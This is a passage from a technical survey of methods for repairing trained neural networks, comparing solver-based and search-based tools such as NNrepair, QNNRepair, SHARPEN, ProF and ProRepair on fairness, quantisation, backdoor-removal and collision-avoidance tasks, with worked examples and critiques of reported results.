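All such scores measure association, and a neuron may be active in every failure only because an earlier neuron passes it a wrong value. Methods that use gradients or causal analysis try to get closer to the cause, but *VeRe Verification Guided Synthesis for Repairing Deep Neural Networks* argues that these methods depend heavily on the quality of the faulty examples and on rules of thumb for choosing layers and neurons. VeRe instead uses a verifier's linear relaxation to estimate how much repairing each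 neuron would help.

### NNrepair: patterns in place of outputs

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) repairs image classifiers by finding suspect neurons and then using the constraint solver Z3 to find new weights. When it repairs a hidden layer, it leaves the later layers out of the problem. It trains a decision tree on neurons' on/off states for many inputs to find, for each class, an activation pattern that usually accompanies a correct answer. If a misclassified input departs from its true class's pattern at some neuron, that neuron is suspect, and the solver must find weights that switch it to the expected state.

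In the paper's small example, two neurons N₀ and N₁ feed a neuron N₂ = ReLU(2N₀ − 1.5N₁), and N₂ is off for every correctly labelled input of class 0. The input (1.5, 2) also belongs to class 0, but it gives N₀ = 2.5 and N₁ = 2.75, so N₂'s sum is 0.875 and N₂ is on. The network misclassifies this input as class 1.

To decide which weight into N₂ to change, Usman and colleagues compare the average size of the signal each weight passes on in failing and passing inputs:

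| Weight into N₂ | Signal at the failing input | Average signal at four passing inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| from N₀ (2) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| from N₁ (−1.5) | 4.13 | 1.31 | 2.81 |

The weight from N₁ has the higher score, so the solver changes it by δ. Switching N₂ off requires 5 + 2.75(−1.5 + δ) ≤ 0, so δ can be at most −0.32. The published solution is −0.4, which also keeps N₂ off at the two passing inputs of class 0.

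Requiring the on/off pattern to match is stricter than necessary here. Before the repair, the two class scores were equal and the network resolved the tie in favour of class 1, so any decrease in this weight would have corrected the label. In other cases, matching the pattern is not enough. For example, the input (0.6, 1) belongs to class 1 and has the same pattern as a correctly labelled input of that class, but the network puts it in class 0. Usman and colleagues correct the label by raising an output weight from 1.5 to 1.6.

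Output-layer repair needs no patterns, because the constraints can compare the class scores directly. Solving for all the classes together was still too hard, so the method computes a separate repaired network for each class, called an expert. It then combines the experts by voting, by confidence or by merging their weight changes into one network. Combining them can undo a repair. For example, if one expert raises an image's class 1 score just above its class 2 score, the expert for class 2 may raise the class 2 score back above the class 1 score.

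These are the best results on three of their tasks:

| Task | Accuracy on the targeted images | Change on ordinary images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a hidden trigger | from 10.4% to 55.9% | −3.1 |
| Digits altered to fool the network | from 28.4% to 38.8% | −3.1 |
| Colour photographs with a hidden trigger | from 15.9% to 19.7% | −0.6 |

The digit classifier had learned to output 7 whenever a white square, the trigger, appeared in the corner. All three results come from output-layer repairs that let the solver change five weights per class. Letting it change more weights or including more images often produced constraints it could not satisfy. For each task, the table gives the combination of experts that did best on the test images, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Z3 took less than a minute per expert, but generating its constraints took 15 minutes to an hour.

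On a digit classifier with no planted fault, the best repair raised accuracy only from 96.34% to 96.54%. Usman and colleagues say that their method gives no formal guarantee.

AutoRIC, another solver-based method, poses repair as a quadratic program, according to *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Such a program needs no branch-and-bound if its objective is convex and every unknown is continuous.

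### QNNRepair: using the full-precision network as a reference

Quantisation shrinks a trained network by storing its weights as 8-bit integers, each standing for a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.1, a neuron's weights of 0.34 and −0.26 become 0.3 and −0.3. If the neuron receives the values 1 and 1.2, its weighted sum changes from 0.028 to −0.06, so it switches from on to off.

In *QNNRepair*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2023) try to reverse such changes. They run the full-precision and 8-bit networks on the same images. An image passes if both networks give the same label and fails otherwise, so the repair images don't need correct labels. A neuron counts as active on an image if its on/off state differs between the two networks. Song and colleagues then rank the neurons with seven standard scores, including Tarantula and DStar.

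For each of the top neurons, they solve a separate program. If w lists the neuron's quantised weights, x the values it receives and δ the weight changes, the program minimises M subject to:

- −M ≤ δᵢ ≤ M for every weight;
- Σ(wᵢ + δᵢ)xᵢ > 0 wherever the neuron is on in the full-precision network and off in the 8-bit one;
- Σ(wᵢ + δᵢ)xᵢ < 0 wherever it is off in the full-precision network and on in the 8-bit one.

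In the example above, the condition is δ₁ + 1.2δ₂ > 0.06, and raising both weights by slightly more than 0.027 meets it. After repairing the chosen number of neurons, the method measures accuracy on separate images. If the accuracy is not good enough, it tries another score or another number of neurons.

For each network, the table compares the best result from repairing 1 to 100 ranked neurons with the average of ten runs that repaired the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer. MobileNetV2 sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and the other networks sort them into ten.

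| Network | Full precision | 8-bit | Ranked neurons repaired | Accuracy, ranked | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv3 | 66.48% | 66.20% | 5 | 66.39% | 66.31% |
| Conv5 | 72.90% | 72.64% | 1 | 72.58% | 72.51% |
| VGGNet | 78.67% | 78.57% | 1 | 79.29% | 78.94% |
| ResNet-18 | 79.32% | 79.16% | 5 | 79.20% | 78.92% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.80% | 65.86% | 10 | 70.77% | 70.75% |

Quantisation had lowered the first four networks' accuracy by less than 0.3 points, so there was little to recover. After repair, ResNet-18 classified four more images in 10,000 correctly, and no repair of Conv5 restored its accuracy before quantisation. Song and colleagues also report the best of the seven scores each time, which favours the ranked neurons.

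MobileNetV2 shows the only large gain, but repairing random neurons worked practically as well as repairing ranked ones. The reported gain of 4.9 points is also hard to explain. The repair changed ten of the 1,000 output neurons, which can correct an image only if its true class is one of those ten or if the network had wrongly chosen one of them. The 8-bit network got 34% of the images wrong. On average, ten random classes include the true class in 1% of these errors and the network's wrong answer in another 1%, so repairing them could raise accuracy by at most about 0.7 points.

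If only those neurons changed, most of the rise must have another cause. The figures before and after the repair may have been measured on different images, since the paper mentions validation sets of 3,923 and 50,000 images. The repaired network may also have run partly at full precision.

Repairing more neurons often lowered accuracy. In VGGNet's output layer, accuracy was 79.29% after repairing one ranked neuron, 69.04% after five and 74.49% after all ten. In the second-to-last layer of Conv3, repairing 30 neurons lowered accuracy to about 59% when they were chosen by ranking and 32% when they were chosen at random, so the ranking reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

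### How long the solver took

Song and colleagues timed the Gurobi solver on all 512 neurons of a VGGNet layer:

| Time for one neuron | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| up to 5 minutes | 75% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 8.98% |
| 10 to 30 minutes | 5.27% |
| 30 minutes to 1 hour | 1.76% |
| no solution | 8.98% |

The reported total time for the layer is nine hours. Running only the neurons that took more than five minutes each, one after another, would take almost 13 hours, so some of the runs presumably overlapped. Ranking the neurons saves time because the repairer can solve for ten of them instead of 512.

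Using fewer repair images also saves time, and on MobileNetV2 it didn't reduce accuracy. When 100 neurons were repaired, the best score gave 70.73% accuracy with ten repair images and 70.70% with 1,000.

### What the QNNRepair program guarantees

Song and colleagues call their program a MILP and say Gurobi failed on some neurons because integer programming is NP-hard. But the only unknowns in the program as printed are M and the weight changes. These are all continuous, so it is a linear program, and they call it one in their pseudocode. If this is the program they ran, NP-hardness does not explain the failures.

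Some of the 46 neurons without a solution may have had contradictory constraints. The printed sums contain no bias, so if one image gives a neuron exactly twice the incoming values that another image does, the two sums have the same sign for any weights. In that case, no repair can switch the neuron on for one image and off for the other.

Integer variables would be useful here because rounding can undo a repair. In the example, the repaired weights of about 0.327 and −0.273 round back to 0.3 and −0.3 when the network stores them in 8 bits. A program that treated each weight as a whole number of quantization steps could instead raise the first weight to 0.4, which is enough because the sum is then 0.04.

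Restoring a neuron's on/off state also may not restore the network's answer. A neuron that outputs 3 in the full-precision network may output barely more than 0 after the repair, because the program only requires a positive sum and minimizes the change. Later layers then receive a very different value. The constraints cover only images on which the neuron's state differs between the two networks, so the repair can change its state on images where it already matched.

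The sign matters even less in the output layer. Suppose the two highest scores are 2.1 for class A and 2.0 for class B at full precision, and quantisation swaps them. The label changes, but both scores are positive in both networks, so the method finds nothing to correct. A linear program that compares the scores directly, like the output-layer repairs described earlier, would avoid this problem.

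### Searching for the weights instead

Other methods rank neurons or weights in a similar way and then search for new values without a solver. They only need to run the network to test each candidate, so they can handle any activation function and any fault that the repairer can measure.

*Arachne* (2019) looks for weights that affect misclassified inputs more than correctly classified ones. Usman and colleagues describe its search as particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate solutions moves towards the best ones found so far. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) says that Arachne uses differential evolution, which forms new candidates from the differences between existing ones, but it may be describing a later version.

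CARE, the method in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022), estimates how much each neuron contributes causally to the fault, then uses particle swarm optimisation to adjust the weights of the highest-ranked neurons.

Sun and colleagues rank neurons with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's result among its members according to what each adds on average. Computing them exactly would take too long, so their tool, SHARPEN, uses an approximation called Deep SHAP that needs one backward pass through the network. SHARPEN selects suspicious layers, then suspicious neurons within them. It then searches for new weights with CMA-ES, a method that repeatedly draws random weight changes, tracks which ones work well together, and draws the next batch near the best. The objective is a weighted sum of the remaining fault, the loss of accuracy, the change in the neurons'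 outputs and the size of the weight change.

In one test, Sun and colleagues removed hidden triggers from image classifiers and compared SHARPEN with CARE and with APRNN, Tao and colleagues' linear-programming tool. The table averages three kinds of trigger and gives changes relative to the values before the repair:

| Network | Method | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
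| VGG13 | SHARPEN | −98.7% | −1.0% | 32 |
| | APRNN | −96.9% | −3.8% | 315 |
| | CARE | −97.9% | −5.8% | 509 |
| ResNet18 | SHARPEN | −99.97% | +4.7% | 28 |
| | APRNN | −99.5% | −21.7% | 189 |
| | CARE | −94.4% | −4.3% | 589 |
| VGG16 | SHARPEN | −91.9% | −5.3% | 181 |
| | APRNN | −83.6% | −0.5% | 1,447 |
| | CARE | −0.8% | −2.2% | 39,867 |

SHARPEN was the fastest and weakened the attacks most on all three networks, though it lost more accuracy than APRNN on VGG16. SHARPEN's developers ran the comparison, and the measurements do not reflect APRNN's guarantee on its listed inputs. SHARPEN also had an unusual advantage, because Sun and colleagues find the suspect neurons by comparing the attacked network with a clean version from before the attack. An owner who still had the clean version could use it instead of repairing the attacked one.

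You et al. tested 16 repair methods under common conditions. The three that rely on a solver or verifier could not run on a 249-layer network for ImageNet. 3M-DNN ran out of memory, and REASSURE and VeRe did not support the architecture. Arachne ran for almost eight hours but corrected only 0.34% of the errors, so being able to run on a network this large was only a modest advantage. In the same study, methods that retrained or fine-tuned the whole network corrected the most errors on average.

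### When the ranking helps

Sun and colleagues also tested the ranking on its own by giving the same search different neurons to repair:

| Fault | Highest-ranked neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger (VGG13) | −99.1% | −0.5% | −0.05% |
| Images altered to fool the network (VGG13) | −95.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |
| Unfairness by race (income data) | −90.8% | −36.4% | −16.7% |

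Each figure is the change in the measured fault. The choice of neurons mattered far more here than in QNNRepair. This may be because a planted trigger depends on relatively few neurons, while quantisation slightly alters the weights throughout a network. Running the repair on a few random selections of the same size is therefore a useful check. If they do as well as the ranked neurons, the ranking has not found the source of the fault.

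The number of selected neurons also affects how well the repair works. For one of the triggers on VGG13, SHARPEN did best with 20 neurons. Sun and colleagues suggest that selecting fewer leaves out neurons the repair needs, while selecting more makes the search harder.

### Which guarantees survive

If a solver encodes the outputs exactly and can change only the weights of the neurons selected by the ranking, the repair is still sound for the listed inputs. As with any partial selection, it is minimal only among changes to those neurons. The method is also no longer complete for the layer, since the ranking may leave out a neuron that every possible repair needs. Adding neurons in ranked order after each proof of infeasibility restores completeness, but in the worst case the solver has to include the whole layer, and the ranking saves no solving time.

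NNrepair's hidden-layer repairs and QNNRepair also lose soundness, even on the listed inputs, because they constrain neurons' on/off states instead of the network's answers. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) accordingly cites Usman and colleagues' work among the heuristic methods without guarantees, although a solver computes the new weights. Running the finished network on every listed input would show whether the repair worked on those inputs. The network tested has to be the one with 8-bit weights for QNNRepair, and the one that combines all the experts for NNrepair.

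## Training first, then solving for the last layer

An output-layer repair cannot change the features it receives, which are the values in the last hidden layer. If two people who should get the same decision have very different features, the solver may have to shrink the output weights until the features hardly matter, which reduces accuracy. Gradient descent can change all the earlier layers at once but does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the constraints. ProF, the fairness repair tool of Ma and colleagues, first trains the early layers to bring the features of similar people closer together, then solves an integer program for the output layer. The solver runs last because further training could break the constraints it has just satisfied.

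### Bounds on the features of similar people

In the fairness example from the first section, x₁ is the protected attribute, x₂ is the other one, and the network computes

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)
- y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

Everyone with x₁ from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1 is in the neighbourhood of the person at (4, 0) and should get the same decision. The network's outputs for this neighbourhood range from −0.6 to 1, on both sides of the threshold of 0.

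ProF needs limits on the features of everyone in the neighbourhood. It computes them by bound propagation, which works layer by layer and gives guaranteed limits for a whole set of inputs. Both weighted sums lie between −6 and 14, so both features lie between 0 and 14. These limits form a box, which implies that the output is at least 1 − 0.1 × 28 = −1.8. The true minimum is −0.6, because the two features cannot both be 14. h₁ reaches 14 only when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1, which makes h₂ equal to 2.

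Symbolic bounds keep part of this connection by expressing each limit in terms of the inputs. The straight line that meets the ReLU curve at −6 and at 14 lies on or above the curve everywhere between, which gives

- 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2
- 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2

At x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1, these bounds allow h₁ = 14 but cap h₂ at 5.6. ProF uses the box in the training step and the symbolic bounds in the integer program. It computes both with auto-LiRPA, a widely used bound propagation tool.

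### Tightening the bounds by training

The sum of the box's widths, 28 in the example, limits how far apart the features of two similar people can be. For each repair input, ProF divides the current sum by its value before training. Gradient descent then minimises the average of these ratios plus the ordinary training loss on a small set of examples. Without the ordinary loss, training could shrink every feature to a constant, so that the network would give everybody the same decision.

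Suppose training halves both weights on x₁, from 1 to 0.5. Each sum now lies between −6 and 10, and the total width falls from 28 to 20. The true outputs range from 0 to 1, so the network is already fair in this neighbourhood, but the box doesn't prove it because it still allows an output of −1. In ProF, training stops after 200 steps whether or not the bounds are tight enough, and the solver deals with what remains.

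### One binary variable for each repair input

The program changes the weights and bias of the output layer and minimises the sum of the absolute changes. For each repair input, either the lowest output over the neighbourhood must be at least 0 or the highest must be below 0. A binary variable selects between these two conditions, as in the earlier either-or encoding, so 100 repair inputs need 100 binary variables.

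The solver can make a different choice for each neighbourhood. The program does not include the correct decisions, so only the preference for small changes protects accuracy at this stage.

### Removing the products of unknowns

The lowest output depends on products such as w₁h₁, where w₁ is an unknown weight and h₁ can take any value in a range. A box makes these products easy to handle because, if h₁ lies between 0 and 14, then w₁h₁ is at least the smaller of 0 and 14w₁, and both are linear in w₁.

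The symbolic bounds describe a polytope whose corners are not so simple, so ProF uses linear programming duality, as REASSURE and REGLO do. Write both output weights as −w, with w positive. Multiply the upper bounds on h₁ and h₂ by w, multiply x₁ ≤ 8 by 1.4w, and add:

w(h₁ + h₂) ≤ w(1.4x₁ + 8.4) ≤ 19.6w

The x₂ terms cancel, so the output is never below 1 − 19.6w. The solver finds these multipliers together with the new weights, and the program stays linear.

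The best multipliers give exactly the lowest output that the symbolic bounds allow, so duality does not loosen the bounds further. Another set does the same for the highest output. Each set has 2(m + d) continuous multipliers per repair input, where m is the number of inputs and d the number of features.

### The price of over-approximation

Each kind of bound covers some combinations of features that no real person in the neighbourhood has. The repair has to be correct for these combinations too, which makes it larger than necessary. For the original example, before any training, the smallest repairs are:

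| Features covered | Worst combinations | New output weights | Total change | Lowest true output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | (14, 14) | −0.036 each | 0.129 | 0.43 |
| symbolic bounds | (14, 5.6) and (5.6, 14) | −0.051 each | 0.098 | 0.18 |
| true feature set | (14, 2) and (2, 14) | −0.0625 each | 0.075 | 0 |

All three repairs give everyone in the neighbourhood a positive decision. A negative decision for everyone would require lowering the bias by more than 1, because a person at (0, 0) has features of 0 and an output equal to the bias. The repair based on the box is 71% larger than the true minimum, and the one based on symbolic bounds is 31% larger. The extra change weakens the features' influence on every other decision.

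After the training step that halved the weights on x₁, the three totals fall to 0.1, 0.04 and 0. The network needs no further repair, but ProF would still change it because the symbolic bounds can't show that it is fair.

Loose bounds can reduce the repaired network's accuracy, but they cannot make this program infeasible. Setting all the output weights to 0 always satisfies it, since the network then gives everybody the same decision. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, programs built on symbolic bounds needed smaller changes than those built on boxes and left the networks more accurate.

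Sometimes bounds are unnecessary. If gender is the only protected attribute and takes two values in the data, and all other attributes stay fixed, the neighbourhood contains two people. The repairer can run both through the trained layers and put their exact features into the program. Bound propagation is useful when there are several protected attributes, or when another attribute may vary over a range.

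### Results on four datasets

The experiments used networks that predict income, credit risk, reoffending and whether a bank customer will take out a deposit. Pairing these networks with protected attributes (gender, race or age) gave nine repair tasks. For each task, Ma and colleagues drew 100 repair inputs at random from the training data. To preserve accuracy, they also used 500 further training examples, or 100 for the small credit dataset.

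They compared ProF with three heuristic methods. FLIP fine-tunes the network on copies of the data with the protected attribute changed. GRFT trains it to give closer outputs to pairs of similar people whom it had treated differently. CARE, described earlier, searches for new weights for suspect neurons. The table counts an input as unfair if someone similar gets a different decision, and averages over the nine tasks:

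| Method | Unfair, repair inputs | Unfair, full dataset | Unfair, random inputs | Accuracy lost (points) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9.22% | 10.56% | 4.79% | – | – |
| FLIP | 3.56% | 4.13% | 1.90% | 1.81 | about 1 |
| CARE | 3.33% | 4.54% | 3.49% | 2.37 | 244 |
| GRFT | 2.78% | 3.02% | 1.31% | 3.32 | about 1 |
| ProF | 0% | 0.43% | 0.33% | 2.27 | 18 |

The 10.56% is the published average, although the nine values behind it average 10.06%. The difference barely affects the comparison.

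The zero for ProF is less impressive than it looks, because over 90% of the repair inputs were already fair. In the bank task, only one of the 100 was unfair. But ProF also constrains the inputs that are already fair, which has some value because fine-tuning can make them unfair. In the credit task with gender as the protected attribute, fine-tuning on flipped copies raised the number of unfair repair inputs from three to seven.

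On the credit dataset, no test found any unfairness after ProF's repair, and accuracy was 69.67% whether the protected attribute was gender or age. About 70% of the applicants in this dataset are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would be about as accurate. The repaired networks may approve nearly everyone. Counting approvals before and after the repair would show whether they do.

Protecting two attributes at once is harder, because more people then count as similar to each person. Over seven such tasks, the average share of unfair inputs fell from 23.9% to 0 among the repair inputs and from 26.26% to 1.85% in the full dataset. In six further tasks, similar people could also differ slightly in another attribute, such as by one hour of work per week. The share of unfair inputs in the full dataset fell from 6.68% to 0.52%. Across these harder tasks, ProF lost an average of 2.90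 points of accuracy, compared with 5.03 for GRFT.

### Outside the guaranteed neighbourhoods

ProF guarantees fairness only in the neighbourhoods of the repair inputs. On the income data, these neighbourhoods cover 100 of the 48,842 people and everyone similar to them, and fairness for the rest can only be measured.

Random sampling can miss rare cases, so Ma and colleagues also ran four tools that search for unfair decisions. On average, the tools found 84% to 95% fewer cases after ProF's repair than before, depending on the tool. The reduction was much smaller for race in the income data, where one tool found only 26% fewer cases.

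If the network has not yet been trained, *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) offers another option. It starts from a network that is provably fair before training, then randomises the sensitive attributes during training in a way that provably adds no bias. This avoids a separate verification step but requires training a new network instead of repairing an existing one.

### Repairing the early layers instead

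ProRepair, the tool in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, comes from the same group and also trains the early layers. But it uses no integer program, and it leaves the later layers unchanged because changing them alters which features count as a given class, which affects every input. In one case study, repairing the later layers with Tao and colleagues' APRNN lowered accuracy by nearly 40 points, while ProRepair lowered it by 1.5.

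ProRepair relies on the preimage of the correct answer, which is the set of all features that the unchanged later layers map to that answer. In the fairness example, the preimage is easy to describe because the output is at least 0 exactly when h₁ + h₂ is at most 10. Describing it becomes difficult with more layers in between. According to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), computing a network's preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

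Researchers therefore approximate preimages. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) does this with a method inspired by random forests, which combine many decision trees, and obtains guarantees that hold with high probability. ProRepair needs only one small box inside the preimage as a target toward which training moves the features.

Suppose the person at (8, 0) should get a positive decision. Their features are (8, 8) and the output is −0.6. ProRepair finds new features for them as follows:

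1. Draw a box around the current features. With a radius of 0.5, it runs from 7.5 to 8.5 in both directions.
2. Use bound propagation through the later layers to find a lower limit on the output anywhere in the box. Here it is −0.7.
3. If the limit is negative, move the centre to the corner where the bound is highest, here (7.5, 7.5), and repeat.

After seven moves, the centre is at (4.5, 4.5) and every point in the box gives an output of at least 0. Gradient descent then adjusts the early layers to bring the person's features towards this centre. Lowering both weights on x₁ from 1 to 0.5625 would put the features exactly at the centre, where the output is 0.1.

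Training aims for the centre of the box because the distance to the box falls to zero at its surface, and training towards the surface could stall just outside. A simpler version of the method used gradients to find a single target point without checking a box around it. This version kept accuracy similarly high but corrected fewer faults that were not on the repair list.

For a list of inputs, ProRepair runs the network on each one and returns the network only if all of them pass. The guarantee comes from this test, not from the box, so any training method that applied the same test would be equally sound. ProRepair can fail to find a repair that exists, and it does not ensure that the weight change is minimal.

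### Splitting regions until the proof succeeds

The point repair above leaves part of the neighbourhood wrong. At (8, 1), the features are now (10.5, 0) and the output is −0.05. To repair a whole region, ProRepair uses a counterexample-guided loop. Bound propagation gives a linear lower limit on the output over the region, and ProRepair takes the corner where this limit is lowest as a candidate counterexample. If the network fails there, ProRepair adds it to the list and trains again.

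If the bounds still don't prove the requirement, ProRepair cuts the region in half and treats each half separately, up to 10,000 pieces. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds. It multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, then splits the input with the largest product.

Suppose training has lowered the weights on x₁ to 0.45. The true minimum over the neighbourhood is then 0.04, but the bound over the whole region is −0.18. Splitting x₁ at 4, then 6, then 7 is enough to prove every piece.

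With weights of 0.5, the true minimum is exactly 0, and the same rule never finishes. The effects of x₂ on the two features cancel in the bound, so the coefficient of x₂ is 0 and ProRepair only splits x₁. The bound for the piece next to x₁ = 8 stays slightly below 0, however narrow the piece becomes. The loop would use up its budget on a network that already meets the requirement, which is another reason to train for a margin.

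ProRepair requires all output conditions to hold at once, so it cannot express an either-or requirement. To use it for fairness, the user would have to choose each neighbourhood's decision in advance. In ProF, the solver chooses it.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden trigger for a chosen label, like the white square in NNrepair's digit images. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* tests repair on 50 triggered images at a time, each of which must get its correct label again. The table averages 12 such tests on ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, covering four datasets and three kinds of trigger:

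| Method | Listed images corrected | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on other triggered images | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 91.2% | 5.9% | – |
| ProRepair | 100% | 89.0% | 74.4% | 1.4 |
| APRNN | 100% | 78.9% | 12.8% | 1,123 |
| I-REPAIR | 38% | 85.0% | 21.5% | 8.7 |
| SEAM | 84% | 52.8% | 34.6% | 3.5 |

I-REPAIR locates suspect weights and fine-tunes them. SEAM trains the network on wrong labels to make it forget, then retrains it on correct ones. Both used extra clean images, equal to 1% of the training data, and neither guarantees success on the listed images. The decoupled method of Sotoudeh and Thakur ran out of memory on one of the four datasets and took up to six and a half hours on the others.

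The gap was wider on VGG networks. ProRepair lowered average accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 87.2% and took at most 2.3 seconds per repair. APRNN found no repair in two of the 12 tests, and its accuracy averaged 25% in the other ten.

These figures may understate what APRNN can do, because it was limited to changing part of one layer to save memory. In the earlier experiments on larger networks, it repaired 50 ordinary misclassified images with little loss of accuracy. Triggered images may be harder to repair because their features probably resemble those of the attacker's chosen class, so changing the last layers also affects genuine members of that class.

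Accuracy on clean images is also an average, so it can stay the same when a repair fixes some wrong answers but breaks some correct ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) compares six other methods for removing backdoors and distinguishes this average from how well a repair preserves the network's benign performance.

ProRepair also did well on digits corrupted by fog, blur and other effects. On a network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, a repair based on 100 foggy digits raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 23% to 82%, compared with 56% for APRNN. Accuracy on clean digits fell by 1.8 points.

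### Regions around adversarial images

Repairing a network against adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool it, means guaranteeing the correct label for every image in a region around the original image. In the experiments, some pixel values could vary slightly within this region and the rest stayed fixed.

When 16 values vary, APRNN has to list all 65,536 corners of the region. On a digit classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, its repairs took more than 12,000 seconds on average, and accuracy fell by as much as 20 points. ProRepair finished in under a second and kept accuracy almost unchanged. On a convolutional network for small colour photographs, with ten varying values, ProRepair succeeded in all 20 attempts, while APRNN failed every time.

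ProRepair's limit is the precision of its bounds. Its developers tried three kinds of bound propagation on the photographs, with 50 repairs for each size of region:

| Values allowed to vary | Interval arithmetic | CROWN-Forward | auto-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 39 | 48 | 49 |
| 100 | 11 | 48 | 48 |
| 140 | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| 160 | 0 | 34 | 41 |

The entries are successful repairs, and the bounds become tighter from left to right. Loose bounds lead to larger changes and lower accuracy in ProF, while in ProRepair they make the proof fail.

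Another test let all 784 pixels of a digit vary, and 49 of 50 repairs succeeded. But each pixel could change by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so no other 8-bit image falls within that range. The result shows that the method can handle many dimensions, but these repairs add little practical protection.

### Aircraft networks

The last experiment used 36 networks of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system and a requirement that applies when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. ProRepair repaired all 36 networks, in 1 to 21 seconds each, and APRNN repaired eight. A complete verifier, which can settle cases that bound propagation leaves open, checked the networks at intervals during ProRepair's runs.

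In its usual form, this safety rule only forbids "clear of conflict" from having the worst score of the five advisories. This is an either-or condition because it holds if any one of the other four scores worse. The experiment required "clear of conflict" to have the best score, which is stricter but avoids the either-or condition.

APRNN's failures may be partly due to how the experimenters divided the input space. They used a little over 500 pieces per network, while Tao and colleagues used 27,600 for the five safety properties in their own aircraft-network repair.

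The comparison also leaves out drawdown, since the paper reports success and time but not how much the networks' other advice changed. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would pass this test. Even without the original data, the experimenters could have measured the repaired networks' agreement with the originals on sampled inputs, as Bauer-Marquart and colleagues did.

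## Judging a repaired network

A solver proves something about a mathematical program. Before accepting a repair, its user also needs to know whether the network that will actually run meets the specification, and what else has changed. These checks go in order, and a repair that fails an early one does not need the later ones:

1. Write down which inputs the guarantee covers, and for which version of the network.
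2. Convert the network to the form in which it will run, then recheck it with a verifier that shares no code or bounds with the repair tool.
3. Measure drawdown on data that played no part in the repair.
4. Measure generalisation on faults of the same kind that were not on the repair list.
5. Put a fine-tuned network, and repairs of randomly chosen neurons, through the same tests.

Setting the thresholds for a successful repair in advance helps. Sun and colleagues define success by two thresholds, one for the remaining fault and one for the loss of accuracy. But they rank methods by a single score, the percentage reduction in the fault plus the percentage change in accuracy. By that measure, a repair that removes 99.5% of attacks and loses 21.7% of accuracy scores the same as one that removes 77.8% and loses no accuracy.

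### Which inputs the guarantee covers

A useful measure of a region repair is the share of recorded operating inputs that fall inside the region. For a point repair with continuous inputs, the share that match a listed point is close to zero, because new inputs rarely match one exactly.

*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020), which introduced the nRepair tool, divides the input space into partitions and tries to repair each one separately. The tool repaired 98.46% of them, and the system can raise an alarm when an input falls in an unrepaired partition. The alarm is useful only if a person or a simpler controller can take over. The percentage of partitions repaired can also differ from the percentage of inputs covered, because the system may spend much of its time in the few unrepaired partitions.

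### Rounding a weight

In the worked example, the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(wx + b) must output at least 0.9 at x = 1 and at most 0.5 at x = 2. The smallest repair, w = 1.4 and b = −1.3, outputs exactly 0.9 and 0.5, the limits of the two conditions.

Suppose the device stores w as a multiple of 1/64 and keeps b at full precision. Rounding w to the nearest multiple, 90/64 or 1.40625, lowers the output at x = 1 to 0.894, which is below the limit. Rounding down to 89/64 raises the output at x = 2 to 0.519, which is above the limit. With this b, every value of w that the device can store violates one of the conditions.

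A margin prevents this. Rounding to the nearest multiple moves w by at most 1/128, so the output moves by less than 0.008 at x = 1 and less than 0.016 at x = 2. Adding these two margins to the program gives w = 1.424 and b = −1.332, a total change of 0.656 instead of 0.6. The device stores w as 91/64, and the outputs are 0.910 and 0.488.

A wider layer needs a larger margin. If a neuron receives 64 values of 1, the same rounding could shift its sum by up to 0.5, and a margin that large may rule out every repair. The repairer can instead treat w as a whole number of steps, as suggested for QNNRepair. This gives w = 90/64 and b = −1.30625, a total change of only 0.6125, but it requires an integer variable for every free weight. Either way, the repairer should round the frozen weights first, because rounding them later changes the values that enter the free layer.

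The recheck should then cover the rounded network. Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode such a network's arithmetic bit by bit in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. However, Wurm cites a proof that verification in finite-precision arithmetic can be PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder than those in co-NP.

### Solver tolerances and wrong bounds

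The solver's tolerances reduce any margin. Gurobi's default tolerance is 10⁻⁶, whatever the constraint's units. This hardly matters for an ankle angle in degrees, but a minimal repair of a classifier tends to leave the correct class tied with its rival, so the wrong class may end up ahead by a millionth.

Poor scaling can also make a solver falsely report that no solution exists. Gurobi's documentation demonstrates this by multiplying the columns of a linear program with a known optimum by random factors, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. With factors of up to 10⁷, the solver found the same optimal value but warned of a constraint violation of 839,220. With factors of up to 10⁸, it reported that the problem was infeasible or unbounded.

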